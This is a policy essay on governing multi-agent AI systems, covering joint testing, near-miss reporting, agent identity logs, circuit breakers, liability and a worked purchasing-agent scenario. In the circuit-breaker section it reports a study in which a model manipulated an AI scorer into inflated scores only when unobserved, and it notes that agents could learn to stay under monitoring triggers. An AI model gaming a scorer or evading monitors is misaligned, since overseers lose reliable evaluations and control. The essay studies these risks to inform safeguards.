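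A risk that developers exclude from their frameworks may be nobody's responsibility. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on rules for a shared platform, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The further a deployment is from control by one organisation, the less its owner can do alone, and no existing actor is responsible for some risks. Including such a risk in a framework doesn't make anyone responsible for it, and could wrongly reassure officials that somebody is dealing with it. A developer that includes a risk should therefore also state what it will not do about that risk.

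The table rates how much force each argument has for each way of including a risk. The ratings are judgments.

| Argument | Naming the risk | Assessing and reporting it | Making deployment depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: each risk needs its own remedy | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Against: remedies need new norms or institutions | Weak | Weak | Strong, unless the developer's own choices create the risk |
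| Against: a longer list dilutes attention | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Against: regulators and elected governments should decide | Weak | Weak | Strong, especially for slow social change |
| For: developers choose scale and permissions | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| For: developers hold usage data | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| For: many agents share one model | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
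| For: developers profit while others bear the risk | Weak | Strong, if outsiders see the results | Moderate, if outsiders check the decision |
| For: an excluded risk may have no owner | Strong | Strong | Weak |

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most objections are to making deployment depend on a risk, while most arguments for inclusion support assessing and reporting it. The main conflict is over cases where a developer's own decisions about scale and permissions create much of the danger. Holding back a release makes sense in those cases, because the developer can remove the danger without deciding a political question. It makes much less sense for gradual disempowerment, where a developer could usefully report which jobs its systems are taking over but has no good way to decide how much automation a society should accept.

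### Tests with many agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, offer the most detailed proposals. They work at Google DeepMind, and one of them, Sébastien Krier, also worked on Shah and colleagues' paper. They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of specialised agents rather than in one model. For example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group can do.

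A developer can test for this by running many copies of its agent alongside other companies' agents and varying their number and connections. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends comparing how agents behave with and without other agents present. It also recommends chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see what happens. The agencies have a category called "structural risks", but it covers failures that spread through one system's connected agents and tools, which a single owner could often fix.

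Rival developers may refuse to share unreleased agents for commercial reasons. Hammond and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum could help coordinate joint tests. For example, an institute could run all the agents itself and publish only the combined result.

The driving and pricing experiments show that group tests can reveal failures that tests of one agent miss, so group tests are ready for use in assessments. But a clean result can't yet show that a system is safe and isn't enough by itself to justify a release. The cyber agencies warn that many evaluations of agents give different results after small changes in wording and reflect only part of real conditions.

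### Assessments triggered by scale

A company could also repeat its assessment whenever use of a model grows tenfold, or whenever the model gets a new power such as making payments. The EU's Digital Services Act already bases some duties on scale. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, including a yearly assessment of systemic risks.

Hammond and colleagues consider stronger measures for the most important systems. Regulators might limit how many agents can interact, charge more for access at busy times, as some cities do for roads, or stagger model updates so that agents do not all change at once. The evidence for limiting the number of agents is mostly theoretical. In mathematical models of simple learning programs, chaotic behaviour becomes more common as the number of agents grows, but Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of this among the advanced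 systems of early 2025.

Nobody knows how many users should trigger action. The threshold should also take permissions into account, because a thousand agents that control power stations are more worrying than a million that write poems. But if crossing the threshold only starts an assessment, setting it too low wastes some staff time and does little other damage.

### Near-miss reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

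The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and keeps the reports confidential. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Nuclear operators have a stricter duty and must report some events that could have disabled a backup cooling system, even if the system wasn't needed at the time.

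AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and most legal duties to report begin only after harm. Governments could collect near-miss reports themselves or appoint an independent body to do so. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already includes near-miss reporting among its criteria for rating countries. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating reports from legal liability and keeping investigators independent of both operators and regulators, as aviation does. Otherwise operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicise them.

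The comparison is weakened by the fact that an agent's near miss may have no witness, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it. Automated monitors only partly solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38% of the incidents. But whenever a person rejects an agent's proposed action or a safety check blocks it, the company can log what would have happened. These records would be an easy place to start. In the power-grid case, such a record would have been useful if an engineer had stopped an earlier bad command.

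### Identity and logs

Investigators can't explain a failure among thousands of agents unless they know who owned each one and what it did. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner, including any agent that another agent creates. Each agent's actions would go into a record that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends a separate set of digital keys for each agent, a register of trusted agents, and one log of everything agents send each other.

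A marketplace can require all this as a condition of entry, but the open internet would need shared standards. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build communication standards that make agents more useful but to underinvest in tools for monitoring and incident reporting, so governments may have to help pay for those tools.

Finance shows that good records are valuable but can take years to build. US regulators needed almost five months to publish their main account of the 2010 flash crash. In 2012 they ordered exchanges to create a single record of share orders, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. A central register of agents would also be an attractive target for attackers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who captured such infrastructure could switch off the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

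### Circuit breakers and fees

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated circuit breakers for agents, based on those used by stock exchanges. If transactions suddenly increased, or one group of agents took an unusual share of some resource, the system would first slow those agents or charge them more. In an emergency, it would pause everything nonessential.

The breaker has to work automatically. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that safeguards must be in place in advance because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise. Even when people have time to intervene, they may not. During the 2003 Iraq war, a US missile defence system that worked automatically fired on a British aircraft and killed its crew of two. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

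Capable agents might learn to stay just below a known trigger, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them. But outsiders can't check whether a developer has kept a promise that depends on a secret number. A developer could publish the kind of trigger it uses and show the number only to a regulator.

Tomašev and colleagues also want AI judges to help decide whether agents have done their work properly, but an AI judge is easier to manipulate than a simple count of orders. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on text that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that another model would score from 0 to 10. About 4% of the time, the first model tricked the scorer into awarding 1,000. It never tried this when told that a person would do the scoring.

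Fees can prevent some rushes without barring anyone. If restaurants charged $1 per reservation, someone booking one table would hardly notice, but an assistant that booked tables at 200 restaurants would cost its user $200. Tomašev and colleagues suggest much smaller fees on dealings between agents, and acknowledge that these would have drawbacks.

### Liability and insurance

Making companies pay for harm would give them a reason to prevent it, without anyone having to list every risk in advance. Hammond and colleagues identify two obstacles. First, courts usually ask whether somebody failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user should have expected the harm, there may be nobody to hold liable. Few court decisions show what people should expect from AI agents. Second, when many agents contribute to a harm, a court has to divide the responsibility.

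Existing law has one way to handle the problem of dividing responsibility, called joint and several liability. Suppose a court finds five companies at fault for a $10 million loss. The victim can collect the full $10 million from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares. A developer could no longer escape liability by showing that its contribution was small, though the victim would still have to prove that the developer was at fault.

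Liability can also discourage companies from looking for risks. If a developer's report warned of a cascade that then happened, the report would be evidence that the developer had foreseen it. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report safety problems. A legislature could also treat failure to assess an obvious risk as negligence, so that a developer couldn't use ignorance as a defence.

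Tomašev and colleagues add that insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without basic controls. But insurers set prices using data on past losses, and there are none for the worst cases. Few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and people who slowly lose political influence would have no specific loss to sue over.

### A purchasing agent for 10 million users

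Suppose a developer plans to release an agent that finds products, compares prices and pays from its user's account. The developer expects 10 million users, each making two purchases a week.

The developer starts by measuring mistakes. In a four-week trial, 10,000 users make 80,000 purchases without a serious error. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the serious error rate is below about 1 in 27,000. At full scale, the agents would make 20 million purchases a week, so the trial doesn't rule out up to 750 serious errors a week. The developer can handle separate errors of this size with a spending limit, refunds and a rule that users approve large purchases. The Australian Signals Directorate says that the people who design or operate a system should decide when it needs human approval, rather than leaving that to the agent.

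Next, the developer runs many copies together. In one simulation, shops hold 4 million packs of a children's fever medicine, and a rumour spreads that it is about to run out. One agent in five orders two packs within the hour, which is reasonable when acting for a worried parent.

| Users | Packs ordered in the first hour | Share of national stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 1% |
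| 1 million | 400,000 | 10% |
| 10 million | 4 million | 100% |

The agent is equally capable in every row and makes no errors. Neither the trial with 10,000 users nor a limit on what each user can spend would have revealed the problem. Shops have rarely needed to prepare for such a rush because people take time to hear a rumour and act on it. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes work only because the number of people and what they can do are limited.

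The developer would run similar simulations with false prices, sellers' own pricing agents, and product descriptions written to influence AI. The cyber agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If the same is true of products, sellers would soon find out.

The developer then sets a release rule that it will not move to the next row of the table if its agents could buy more than 5% of the stock of any essential product in an hour. It can expand to 100,000 users straight away, but needs a safeguard before it reaches a million, so it builds a circuit breaker that caps orders for any product at five times their normal rate. At full scale, the agents normally order 1,000 packs of the medicine an hour, so the breaker allows 5,000. The stock would then last about a month instead of an hour, ignoring other customers and new deliveries. The drawback is that some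 parents who really need the medicine will have to find it themselves.

The developer also rechecks the agent's permissions at every stage. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and approves payments through it. That is misuse, but repeated checks would also catch permissions that had become dangerous for other reasons.

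Before release, the developer would publish the results of the simulations with the breaker on and off, and explain why it accepts the remaining risk. After release, it would report every time the breaker was triggered and patterns in the purchases that users rejected. Even a national shortage of one medicine would probably fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so a framework limited to severe harm might require only the assessment and a short explanation. The developer would have to reassess the risk if the agent began to buy supplies for hospitals.

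A developer can control only its own agents. If a rival with another 10 million users had no breaker, its agents would order all 4 million packs anyway, and the careful developer's customers would get almost none. The shortage would then be structural, because neither company could prevent it alone. Shops could still limit how quickly they sell, as many supermarkets limited purchases in 2020, and a regulator could require breakers on every purchasing agent. Both are more likely to act before the first shortage if a developer has shown them the simulation.
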